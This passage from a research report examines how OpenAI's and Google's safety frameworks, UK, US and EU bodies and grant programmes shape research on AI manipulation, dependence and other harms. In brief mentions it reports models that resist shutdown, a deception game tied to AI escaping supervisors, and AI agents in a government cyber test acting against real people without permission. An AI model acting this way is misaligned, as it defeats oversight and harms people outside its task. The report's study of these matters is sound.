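OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how such a policy directs research. For each "tracked category" of risk, staff write a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm. They set two thresholds, High and Critical, and run automated tests on every major new model to see whether it has reached them. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's top leadership, who decide with oversight from a board committee. A model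 that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before it goes on sale, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

A tracked category therefore brings regular work and the power to delay a product. The researcher on the cliffhanger project has neither, and would have to argue for it again each time the company set its budget.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy. It graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025 still listed persuasion (OpenAI, 2025), but version 2 of the framework removed it two months later.

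OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), recent models had already reached medium for persuasion, so a higher rating could have blocked a release. That gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop persuasion as a category, though nothing published shows that it did so for that reason. OpenAI abolished the "low" and "medium" grades for every category at the same time.

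The reason OpenAI gave was that the framework deals only with severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To become a tracked category, a risk has to meet five criteria:

- there is a plausible route from the capability to severe harm
- tests can measure the capability
- the harm would be severe by the definition above
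- the harm is new, in that nobody could have caused it on that scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of about 2021
- the harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly undo it

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not explain which of the five they fail. The manipulative reply to the houseplant plan ("Sign the lease this week and prove them wrong") can be checked against some of them. If five million users each lost $40,000 this way, the damage would reach $200 billion. Those users would be under 0.5% of the people who use chatbots, so a severe total is at least conceivable. The harm might also count as new, because salespeople have always pressed individuals like this but could not hold a private conversation with each of a billion people. The last criterion is probably the hardest to meet, because the losses would accumulate over months and the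 company could retrain the model once it noticed them.

That criterion makes sense for a policy meant to stop a release. If a harm is slow and reversible, the company has time to correct it after launch, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus. But the criterion excludes slow harms however large they become, and it depends on someone watching for them.

OpenAI could have moved persuasion to Version 2's second list, "research categories", which covers capabilities that fail the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons there, along with a model's ability to replicate itself. Persuasion appears only within another category, long-range autonomy, which includes the ability to trick people as one step in a cyberattack.

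OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need solutions across society. It said it would keep banning the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigating influence operations, and supporting standards and state laws that help people identify where online content came from. It also promised to keep studying the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. The research could continue, but its results would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Fortune reported that specialists disagreed about the update as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, expressing concerns.

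### Why Google added manipulation

Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model reaches that level if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the same update addressed models that might stop people from switching them off.

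Google explained the new level mostly by pointing to its researchers' earlier work on how AI systems manipulate people, which the level put to use. Both companies think a framework should cover only severe harm, but they disagree on whether manipulation could be that severe and whether tests before release can reveal the danger.

Google's later research supports parts of both positions. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers recorded each person's attitude to a topic, such as an investment or a dietary supplement. They then randomly assigned participants to a condition without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a model given a goal but no such instructions. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act on them. They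 also counted how often the models used manipulative tactics.

The studies show that a company can test for manipulation, and Google has used the method on its Gemini 3 Pro model. It also published the materials so that others can repeat the work. But a model's success at manipulation on one topic did not predict its success on another, and King warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not match behaviour outside it. Passing a test on investments and supplements would therefore be little evidence of how a model would behave on elections or family quarrels. OpenAI could fairly cite this as a reason to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand, though monitoring cannot prevent the first harms and detects only the kinds the company looks for.

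### Manipulation and dependence in the current policies

Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's policies in May 2026 because of the law. OpenAI (2026) announced a second document explaining how the company meets new rules in California and the European Union, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A model policy that METR (2025) based mainly on that code lists harmful manipulation as one of four main kinds of risk. METR last updated the policy in August 2025, a month before Google's change. Flynn and colleagues do not mention the code, but Google may well have had it in mind.

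OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the same four kinds of risk: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It describes three tiers of increasing danger for each of the first three, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess manipulation risk, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand. The framework lists manipulation again, but sets no test result for it that would stop a launch.

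OpenAI's examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, in which someone uses the model against the public. The definition of severe harm also fits such events better than ordinary conversations. It includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. If 25,000 users each lost $40,000 on bad business plans, their losses would total $1 billion, but would be hard to call a single incident.

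Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, has a similar limit. It places manipulation under misuse, meaning harm by "threat actors" who exploit a model. A Google chatbot that pressed lonely users to keep talking would not obviously count, because no outsider would be involved. The update also introduced lower warning levels for less extreme risks, but only for weapons, automated AI research and misaligned models. Manipulation and hacking have none so far. Google says its other responsibility practices deal with risks outside the framework.

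Anthropic also left manipulation out of the October 2024 version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. That version mentioned highly persuasive models as a possible danger, but the company did not yet understand the danger well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic addresses everyday problems such as excessive engagement in a different document, Claude's constitution, which directly affects training and so may do more for the ordinary user than a threshold for catastrophic manipulation would. But a company can train a model to avoid a behaviour without publishing any measure of whether the training worked.

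Neither OpenAI nor Google has made users' dependence on chatbots a risk category in these frameworks. The omission is defensible, since no one has shown that dependence could kill thousands of people, but researchers who study it have to rely on other parts of their companies for support. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and containment, but not persuasion.

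### What companies pay outsiders to study

Companies also fund outside research, and effects on users get more attention there. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) offers $5 million for research on people aged 13 to 17. Its *EMEA Youth & Wellbeing Grant* (2026) supports youth organisations and researchers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. OpenAI has a separate programme for mental health research. For technical research, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for Tinker, the company's service for customising AI models.

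| Programme | Subject | Size | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, teenagers | Emotional and social development, patterns of use, safeguards | $5M in all, up to $1M each | Interim update and final report to OpenAI; publication encouraged but optional |
| OpenAI, EMEA youth | Child safety, well-being, AI literacy | €500,000 in all, usually €25,000–100,000 each | Registration in the region; willingness to share methods and findings |
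| Thinking Machines Lab | Misuse and misalignment of models that anyone can download | Up to $50,000 each | Payment in credits for the company's own service |

The programme for teenagers is the most useful of these to someone like the doctoral student. It covers social connection, emotional development and the relationship between AI and human company, and it accepts experiments, interviews and long-term observation. Five million dollars would pay for about 16 studies at $300,000 each, the cost of a project that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees could not run. The sum is also about a thirtieth of what Coefficient Giving approved for Resolution, a single alignment organisation.

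OpenAI asks for findings that are trustworthy whether or not they favour AI companies, and applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. But the company keeps a good deal of influence. Its own experts and advisers choose the winners. They may prefer research on ChatGPT, and they consider how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research. Grantees send an update in early 2027, with early findings where appropriate, so OpenAI could learn of a problem long before the public does. That might help it fix the problem sooner, but it would also give the company time to prepare a response. The terms don't require researchers to publish their findings.

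For the European programme, OpenAI's legal and communications departments must approve each award before the applicant receives any money. They have no stated power over research results, but a communications department is unlikely to favour an applicant whose last paper embarrassed the company.

Thinking Machines Lab's suggested topics include hacking, filters for dangerous training data, safeguards that survive later changes to a model, and reward hacking. None concerns how chatbots treat lonely or gullible users, although the company describes its list as incomplete. Paying in credits also favours some kinds of research, because a team can use credits to retrain models but not to pay 500 volunteers.

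AI companies do much of their alignment research themselves, so these programmes are a poor guide to whether companies care more about teenagers than about alignment. Outside grants are more useful in fields such as child development, where an AI company has few experts and the public might not believe the company's own findings.

### Influence on what researchers study

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) provides the largest set of figures on company funding. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022 and identifies funders from the acknowledgements. It counts any funder that is neither public nor non-profit as industry, so its "Big Tech" also includes smaller companies.

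Industry funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022 it funded 10%, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51% and the rest listed no funder. The industry figures are minimums because some researchers forget to name a funder and many receive free computing or data instead of money. The database did not include NeurIPS, one of the most important conferences.

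Industry-funded papers receive more citations, with a median of 86, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no funding. The study also reports that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but this comparison is misleading because the threshold differs between groups. The percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. An industry-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, while a paper with public or non-profit funding needed 893.

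The medians are more reliable, but they do not show that company money caused the citations. Companies may choose researchers who are already successful, and they produce software that thousands of later papers cite. Gnewuch and Ruas report a correlation of only 0.133 between funding type and citations. They interpret this as 13.3% of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

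The tendency to cite papers from the same group is weaker among industry-funded papers than in the other two groups, although the study's title also refers to "greater insularity". Industry-funded papers cite each other about 2 percentage points more than other papers cite them.

Industry-funded papers cite a slightly narrower range of fields. Each group's ten most-cited fields account for 77% of citations in industry-funded papers, 75% in papers with other funding and 72% in unfunded ones. Industry-funded work also leans towards language and away from mathematical theory. These fields are too broad to separate a paper on sycophancy from one on covert advertising, and the data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released.

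Better evidence of companies' influence on research topics comes from particular cases, mostly from social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that companies steer research towards what users do and away from how products work. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of labels and "nudges" that discourage people from sharing false stories. Such studies can be sound and still leave the recommendation system unexamined. In a current project with Meta, four outside teams will get data on teenagers' use of its platform, but they are not allowed to ask what content the teenagers saw. Meta's own staff had studied this and found that material close to promoting eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, compared with 3.3% for others.

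A chatbot company would do the equivalent by funding studies of why some teenagers become dependent while withholding the reward signals used to train the model. The OpenAI programme invites research on design, but its call for proposals does not offer usage records or training details, so applicants will find it easier to study teenagers than the chatbot's design.

### Influence on what researchers find

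A company can change the balance of findings by choosing which researchers to fund, without asking anyone to alter a result. For example, two honest researchers might study emotional dependence on chatbots. One asks people to give up their chatbot for three weeks and compares them with people who keep using theirs. The other follows users for three years. If dependence takes years to develop and does not vanish in three weeks, the first study is likely to miss it. If a company funds only the first researcher, it gets reassuring results, that researcher gets promoted, and students copy the method. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection".

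In other industries, strong evidence links a study's findings to its source of funding. Studies funded by drug or device manufacturers routinely report better treatment results than studies without such funding. Scientists with tobacco funding were less likely to connect second-hand smoke with lung cancer, and reviewers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. In each case, many researchers had studied the same question, some with industry money and some without, so their findings could be compared. Research on chatbots is too new to allow many such comparisons.

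Social media provides closer examples, though they are harder to interpret. In an experiment around the 2020 US election, leaving Meta's platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The result was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.015, where the usual limit is 0.05), but not after a correction for the number of outcomes in the study (p = 0.076). Meta's researchers had used a looser limit of 0.1 in a paper on the platform's benefits for well-being. The correction is good practice, so the election team may have made the right choice. The complaint is that the favourable finding was held to a looser standard than the unfavourable one, but two papers are not enough to establish a pattern.

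A more serious problem with the 2020 research is that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study period. It did not disclose them at publication, so the journal's reviewers could not take them into account. The outside academics may have done everything properly and still have measured a platform with unusually little harmful content. An independent observer of the collaboration called it "independence by permission".

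Readers could allow for such influence if they knew about it, but researchers often fail to disclose it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people who had received Meta awards or fellowships, but only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's funding. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since one person may publish ten papers and another none. The team also found papers whose authors did not mention their ties, and some whose authors named a company as funder but declared no competing interests. They attribute most of this to lax habits in the field rather than deliberate concealment.

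### What only companies can provide

The main reply to these worries is that companies have data and people that nobody else has. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept much of this. They oppose completely separating industry and universities, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps their ideas reach real products. For example, an outsider could have suspected the difference between the two groups of teenagers in Meta's figures on eating-disorder content, but only Meta could measure it across their feeds.

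The same example shows a weakness in the reply, because the public learned much of what Meta's researchers knew from leaks. Internal researchers' access to data helps the public only if the company lets them publish what they find. Outside researchers have proposed ways to get company data themselves, which would reduce the need to trust the company's decision about what to publish.

Skilled researchers are harder to replace. Earlier research that Gnewuch and Ruas cite found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions move to industry. In industry, they can test unreleased models and suggest changes to training, which a professor with a grant cannot do. If universities refused all contact with companies, they would lose the advice of many of the people who understand these systems best.

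But some useful studies do not need anything secret. Google recruited participants for its manipulation research and gave them artificial tasks. A university team with enough money could have done much the same with a public chatbot, and since March 2026 it could also have used Google's own materials. For the doctoral student with a question about emotional pressure, the only obstacle might be the cost of several hundred volunteers.

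## Governments: what public money and official rules favour

Governments influence research on AI harms by giving grants, employing their own scientists, and writing rules that oblige companies to study particular risks. Officials choose the topics for grant competitions. Scientists in a government institute can take up problems that no applicant has proposed. When a rule requires the research, the company whose product might be causing the harm carries it out.

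### Britain: from safety to security

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government said the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

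Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true of its model testing, since the first results it published, in May 2024, already covered cyberattacks, chemistry, biology and AI agents. But the announcement gave researchers who study discrimination a clear reason to look elsewhere for a partner or a grant.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on how data and AI can benefit society, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, said in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government seemed to be turning from "safety" towards "national security". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the new partnership with a defence laboratory, arguing that advanced AI models have their own security weaknesses.

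The change did not displace research on misaligned AI. Ten days later, the government warned in a statement to the House of Commons (Parallel Parliament, 2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. The government therefore treated loss of control, but not discrimination, as a security problem.

### What the institute studies itself

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced AI makes worse, and that a government body is well placed to reduce.

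Human influence is the area closest to the student's question. It includes deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and subtle influence on users "for commercial or political ends". The manipulative reply to the houseplant plan clearly fits. So does the advertisement for Planner Pro, because the chatbot conceals who owns the product. A nightly cliffhanger might strengthen an emotional bond. The institute also planned to test whether people who ask AI for advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Its view of manipulation is much broader than that in OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks, which mostly cover outsiders misusing a model.

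Much of this research consists of laboratory experiments with people. In one, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player and tries to work out that player's gender. The researchers instruct the second player to be honest or deceptive, and a chatbot can take either role. Over many rounds, they can compare how well people and chatbots deceive and detect deception. The institute justifies the game partly by its relevance to loss of control, since an AI system might need to deceive its supervisors to escape their control. Research on manipulation is probably easier to sustain in a security institute if it is also relevant to loss of control.

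The institute's output leans towards other subjects. Between the change of name and the end of October 2026, it labelled four posts on its blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, "Human Influence" and twelve "Red Team", the name of the group that attacks safeguards and tests models for misalignment. The four covered persuasion, political information for voters, sycophancy, and whether AI systems admit to being AI. None was mainly about emotional dependence or covert advertising. These counts are a rough measure because many posts, including most of those on hacking, have no label, and because a post may describe a large experiment or announce a partnership.

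The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, does cover emotional reliance. It says that over a third of British people have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. The institute asked 2,028 people how often they did so, but the figure groups people who once asked a chatbot for comfort with people who depend on one every evening. The institute also studied a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, a companionship app. Negative posts rose sharply when the service went down, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post during an outage are probably among the most attached, so the posts can't show how common the problem is. Randomised trials would give better evidence of what causes dependence, and the institute says it has begun to use them.

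The trade body techUK, in its summary *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, highlights a finding that whatever makes models more persuasive tends to make them less accurate.

This government institute has an advantage over universities because it has priority access to leading models and tests some of them before release. But its work with Anthropic and OpenAI is voluntary, and it withholds some of its methods because they are sensitive.

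Accidents can also redirect government research, as they do research at companies. In 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission. It later published posts explaining how it had tightened its security and why the model had behaved that way. An event like that can take up months of staff time even if nobody writes a new research agenda.

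### The Alignment Project

The institute also runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for outside researchers that opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. Coefficient Giving reports $168 million for that year because it also counts spending on security and on training people for the field.

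By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff judged each on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. They then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, less than 7.5% of applications, received grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of around £450,000.

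To qualify, a project had to help stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security", or help design systems that would not try to. The programme's list of questions runs from mathematics to economics and psychology. According to its introduction to the list, The Alignment Project deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. It was looking for neglected approaches to alignment rather than neglected harms.

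Some of the research could still help ordinary users. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cognitive Science* topic covers how to deal with systematic errors in the human judgements that companies use to train models. People who rate flattering answers more highly make this kind of error, so a project on sycophancy would fit well. Two of the winners, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, are modelling how an AI system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. But researchers who wanted to count covert advertisements would struggle to show that the advertisements threatened collective security.

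The fund's backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), which is about a fifth of the total and 50% more than the $5 million it offered for research on teenagers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant does not influence which projects are selected. This is believable, because OpenAI joined after the institute had published its topics. But OpenAI could still choose which programme to enlarge, and the one it chose was unlikely to fund research into how ChatGPT makes money.

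The field is also so small that some people have several roles in it. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI scientist, is one of the advisers on the fund's research focus, and LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won one of its grants. This suggests how a fairly small group can affect both the choice of topics and the research itself, though it is not evidence of favouritism, since the institute says that reviewers and the board judged the proposals. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the fund opened, now leads Resolution, for which Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, several times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

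In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised a second funding round that summer. Its *The Alignment Project* page now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* page describes two smaller schemes. One supported 20 projects on the risks of using AI in systems such as hospitals, financial markets and power grids. The other, the Challenge Fund, offered £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and non-profits anywhere in the world. It had four priority topics but accepted other ideas relevant to safe AI. The maximum grant would pay for most of the $300,000 study that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees could not run. But the fund normally paid monthly in arrears, after researchers had met agreed milestones, so the university would have had to pay the volunteers before receiving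 the money.

### Where new British money is going

Much larger sums came in the autumn of 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes these items:

| Recipient or programme | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165M | Detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120M extra | Testing AI systems, research and technical standards |
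| National vulnerability centre | £70M | Finding weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60M | Using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks |
| Research on jobs | £10M a year | Understanding how AI will change work |

None of these items is specifically for manipulation, dependence or commercial harms, though the institute could spend some of its £120 million on them. The biology and cyber figures also include much spending that is not research on AI risk. For example, a government might buy better software to protect hospitals from attackers, whether or not those attackers use AI.

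Responsibility for these harms is now also split. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, from July 2026, moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Online safety and disinformation went to the culture department, which is also responsible for youth policy. A study of teenagers who cannot stop talking to a chatbot would seem to fall to the culture department, but the scientists best equipped to test the chatbot work for the Cabinet Office. The two departments can cooperate if someone in each makes it a priority.

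Ministers' attention has since moved further towards loss of control. Byrne (2026), in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, quotes a letter from the institute to the prime minister dated 29 November. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development, though it called the eventual extent "highly uncertain". The next day Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and promised to put the issue at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. Work on those standards will draw on the same staff as the rest of the institute's agenda.

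### The United States: a new list of acceptable topics

US government priorities changed soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In March, Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had revised its agreement with the companies and researchers in its AI safety consortium. The institute removed references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and asked partners to prioritise reducing ideological bias.

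This was nearly the reverse of the British exclusion of bias, but the two governments meant different things by "bias". AI ethics researchers usually mean discrimination against groups of people, whereas the American instruction was about political slant in what a model writes.

In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US university research, announced that it was ending grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including grants on misinformation and disinformation. It argued that research to combat them could be used to restrict lawful speech. The decision also threatened research on manipulation, because a team that studies how false stories spread may have the survey panels and experience needed to study how chatbots change people's minds. Flattery and covert advertising raise fewer free-speech questions, but a cautious applicant might avoid the whole area.

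Testing for security risks fared better. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A year later the centre and its British counterpart were jointly testing the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

### The European Union: making companies do the research

European rules address manipulation more explicitly. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories that make the most advanced models must assess four named systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

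The code covers manipulation that strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot pressing one person into signing a lease would be too small a case to count, but the same tactic used on five million customers might qualify. A company would therefore need to look for patterns across its users as well as at single conversations.

The evidence that the code has changed company policies is stronger than the evidence that it has produced new research. The code helped bring manipulation back into OpenAI's policies. Google DeepMind's experiments are the kind the code seems to call for, but its researchers were studying manipulation before the code existed. The obligation may have encouraged Google to continue, though that would be hard to detect from outside.

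Companies may also do research that regulators see but other scientists don't. Those that sign the code report their assessments to the European Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when doing so would help address the risk. The code could therefore make a product safer without giving other scientists any new data.

### How international reports arrange the harms

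Governments also support reviews that summarise the science for officials around the world. The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Bengio, sorts risks by how they arise and does not rank them. Its three groups are malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
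| Malfunctions | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Effects on jobs, threats to human autonomy |

Manipulation is in the first group, next to weapons, because the report mainly covers people who use AI to influence others. Emotional reliance on AI companions is in the third group, under autonomy. Sorting by cause makes sense, but it separates two behaviours that the same chatbot could show in one conversation. A company that trained its chatbot to keep people talking would be neither a malicious user in the ordinary sense nor the victim of a malfunction.

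The report's choice of topics is a better sign of priorities than the order they appear in. The 2025 edition had separate sections on bias, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition concentrates on newer risks from the most capable systems and has no separate sections on those three topics.

The Singapore Consensus, which grew out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials in April 2025, divides research by type of work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. People who disagree about which harms matter most can support all three. But funders can still decide what the monitoring is for. Under the same heading, they could pay for software that detects questions about nerve gas or software that detects when a lonely user has been online for nine hours.

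### What consumer regulators can find out

Consumer protection bodies ask different questions. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their chatbots work as companions. It asked how the companies earn money from users' engagement, how they design and approve characters, what they do with personal information, and how they test for harm to children before and after release.

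Researchers could rarely get this information through a grant. A university can pay volunteers to use a chatbot for a month, but it cannot require the company to explain why the chatbot ends its messages with questions. The commission can demand such answers for a general study without first accusing anyone of breaking the law. It also does not need to link the harm to a catastrophe, because how a company treats its customers is central to consumer protection.

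The disadvantages are secrecy and delay. Companies' answers may contain trade secrets, so the commission usually publishes general findings rather than the underlying records. Its study of social media and video-streaming companies began with orders in December 2020 and produced a report in September 2024. On a similar timetable, researchers would get the findings on AI companions in 2029, when people would be using very different chatbots.

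## What gets published: counts of papers by type of harm

Funders, companies and governments use budgets and policies to set out what they want studied, but published papers show what researchers finished and reviewers accepted. Five recent studies count AI papers by topic. Their estimates differ even on how much AI safety research there is, because each team made its own choices about where to look and what to count.

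Search terms and topic categories both affect the published counts. Suppose a conference accepts the doctoral student's study of emotional pressure from chatbots. A search of abstracts for "persuasive" would miss the paper if the student had written "manipulative" instead. Someone sorting papers into a fixed list of topics might have to file it under misinformation if the list had no category for manipulation.

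### How much AI safety research there is

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, two other leading machine-learning conferences and the main conferences on language technology. It counted over 2,000 of about 18,000 papers from 2025, or about 12%, as AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro, covers a similar set of conferences plus three on ethics and society. It counted 1,282 of 20,160 papers from 2025, or 6.4%, as safety.

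Much of the difference comes from how each study defines AI safety. Chalkidis and Søgaard use something close to the broad sense, which includes discrimination, hate speech and false information. Silva uses the narrow sense and puts each paper in exactly one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. A paper on racist language from a chatbot would count as safety in the first study and usually as ethics in the second.

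Silva counted 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers at the seven machine-learning and language conferences in 2025. Together these 2,091 papers are 10.6% of the total, which is close to the figure in *Brainrot*. The match is partly luck, because the two studies do not cover quite the same conferences and Silva puts most work on factual errors in the reliability class. But it suggests that the two teams saw much the same literature and labelled it differently.

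The measured trend also depends on how safety is defined. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that safety grew from about 9% of papers in 2022 to 12% in 2025. Silva found that it grew from 1.5% in 2023 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics, which stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of papers from 2020 onwards. Most of the recent growth was therefore in safety in the narrow sense.

The balance between ethics and safety papers is uncertain. Silva found 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025, nearly twice the 2,182 on safety. Roytburg and Miller, who examined twelve conferences over the same years, found almost equal numbers, with 2,959 papers purely on ethics, 2,874 purely on safety and 609 that mixed the two. They count work on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual) as safety, whereas Silva mostly does not. Either field can be made to look larger, depending on the definitions used.

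Deciding what each paper is about introduces further errors. Keyword searches confuse different meanings of a word. For example, "alignment" can refer to lining up two images. Silva therefore had a language model read every title and abstract, and checked samples with a second model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on which papers to keep as possible safety or ethics research. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, but most papers passed, so two careless readers would often have agreed by chance. One author reviewed the disagreements and sided with the original label in 73% of cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so shared mistakes would remain.

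### What the safety papers study

Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers in Silva's collection. Interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has 761 papers. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 422, and alignment training has 398.

Only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total, cover the topics most obviously connected with catastrophe: 14 on scheming and deception by AI systems, 11 on tests for dangerous capabilities, 2 on controlling systems that might be untrustworthy and 1 on biological risk. Silva concludes that the dangers the field talks about most in public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work.

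That conclusion is probably too strong. The study gives each paper only one main topic, but its topics mix methods, such as interpretability, with kinds of harm, such as biological risk. A researcher who looks inside a model for signs that it is planning to deceive people may be worried about catastrophe, but the study could easily count the paper as interpretability.

The study also leaves out preprints, workshops, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears there, including reports from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 1.3% therefore describes what the main conferences accept, which may differ a good deal from what safety researchers work on.

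The same problem makes the study unhelpful for counting papers on harms to chatbot users. It has 20 categories for ethics and 19 for safety, but none for sycophancy, manipulation or engagement. A paper on reducing flattery might be classified under alignment training, and one on provoking it under red-teaming.

By Silva's count, about 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, such as a score on a set of test questions. Only 1.1%, or about 24 papers in six years, include a study of people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers. About 0.8% of safety papers draw on evidence from systems already in use. Automated scores can measure sycophantic agreement, but few of these papers could have shown how cliffhangers affect a chatbot's users.

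The study focuses on racial harm, where the division between fields is very clear. Of 254 papers that focus on race, 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5% of all the papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none names Black communities.

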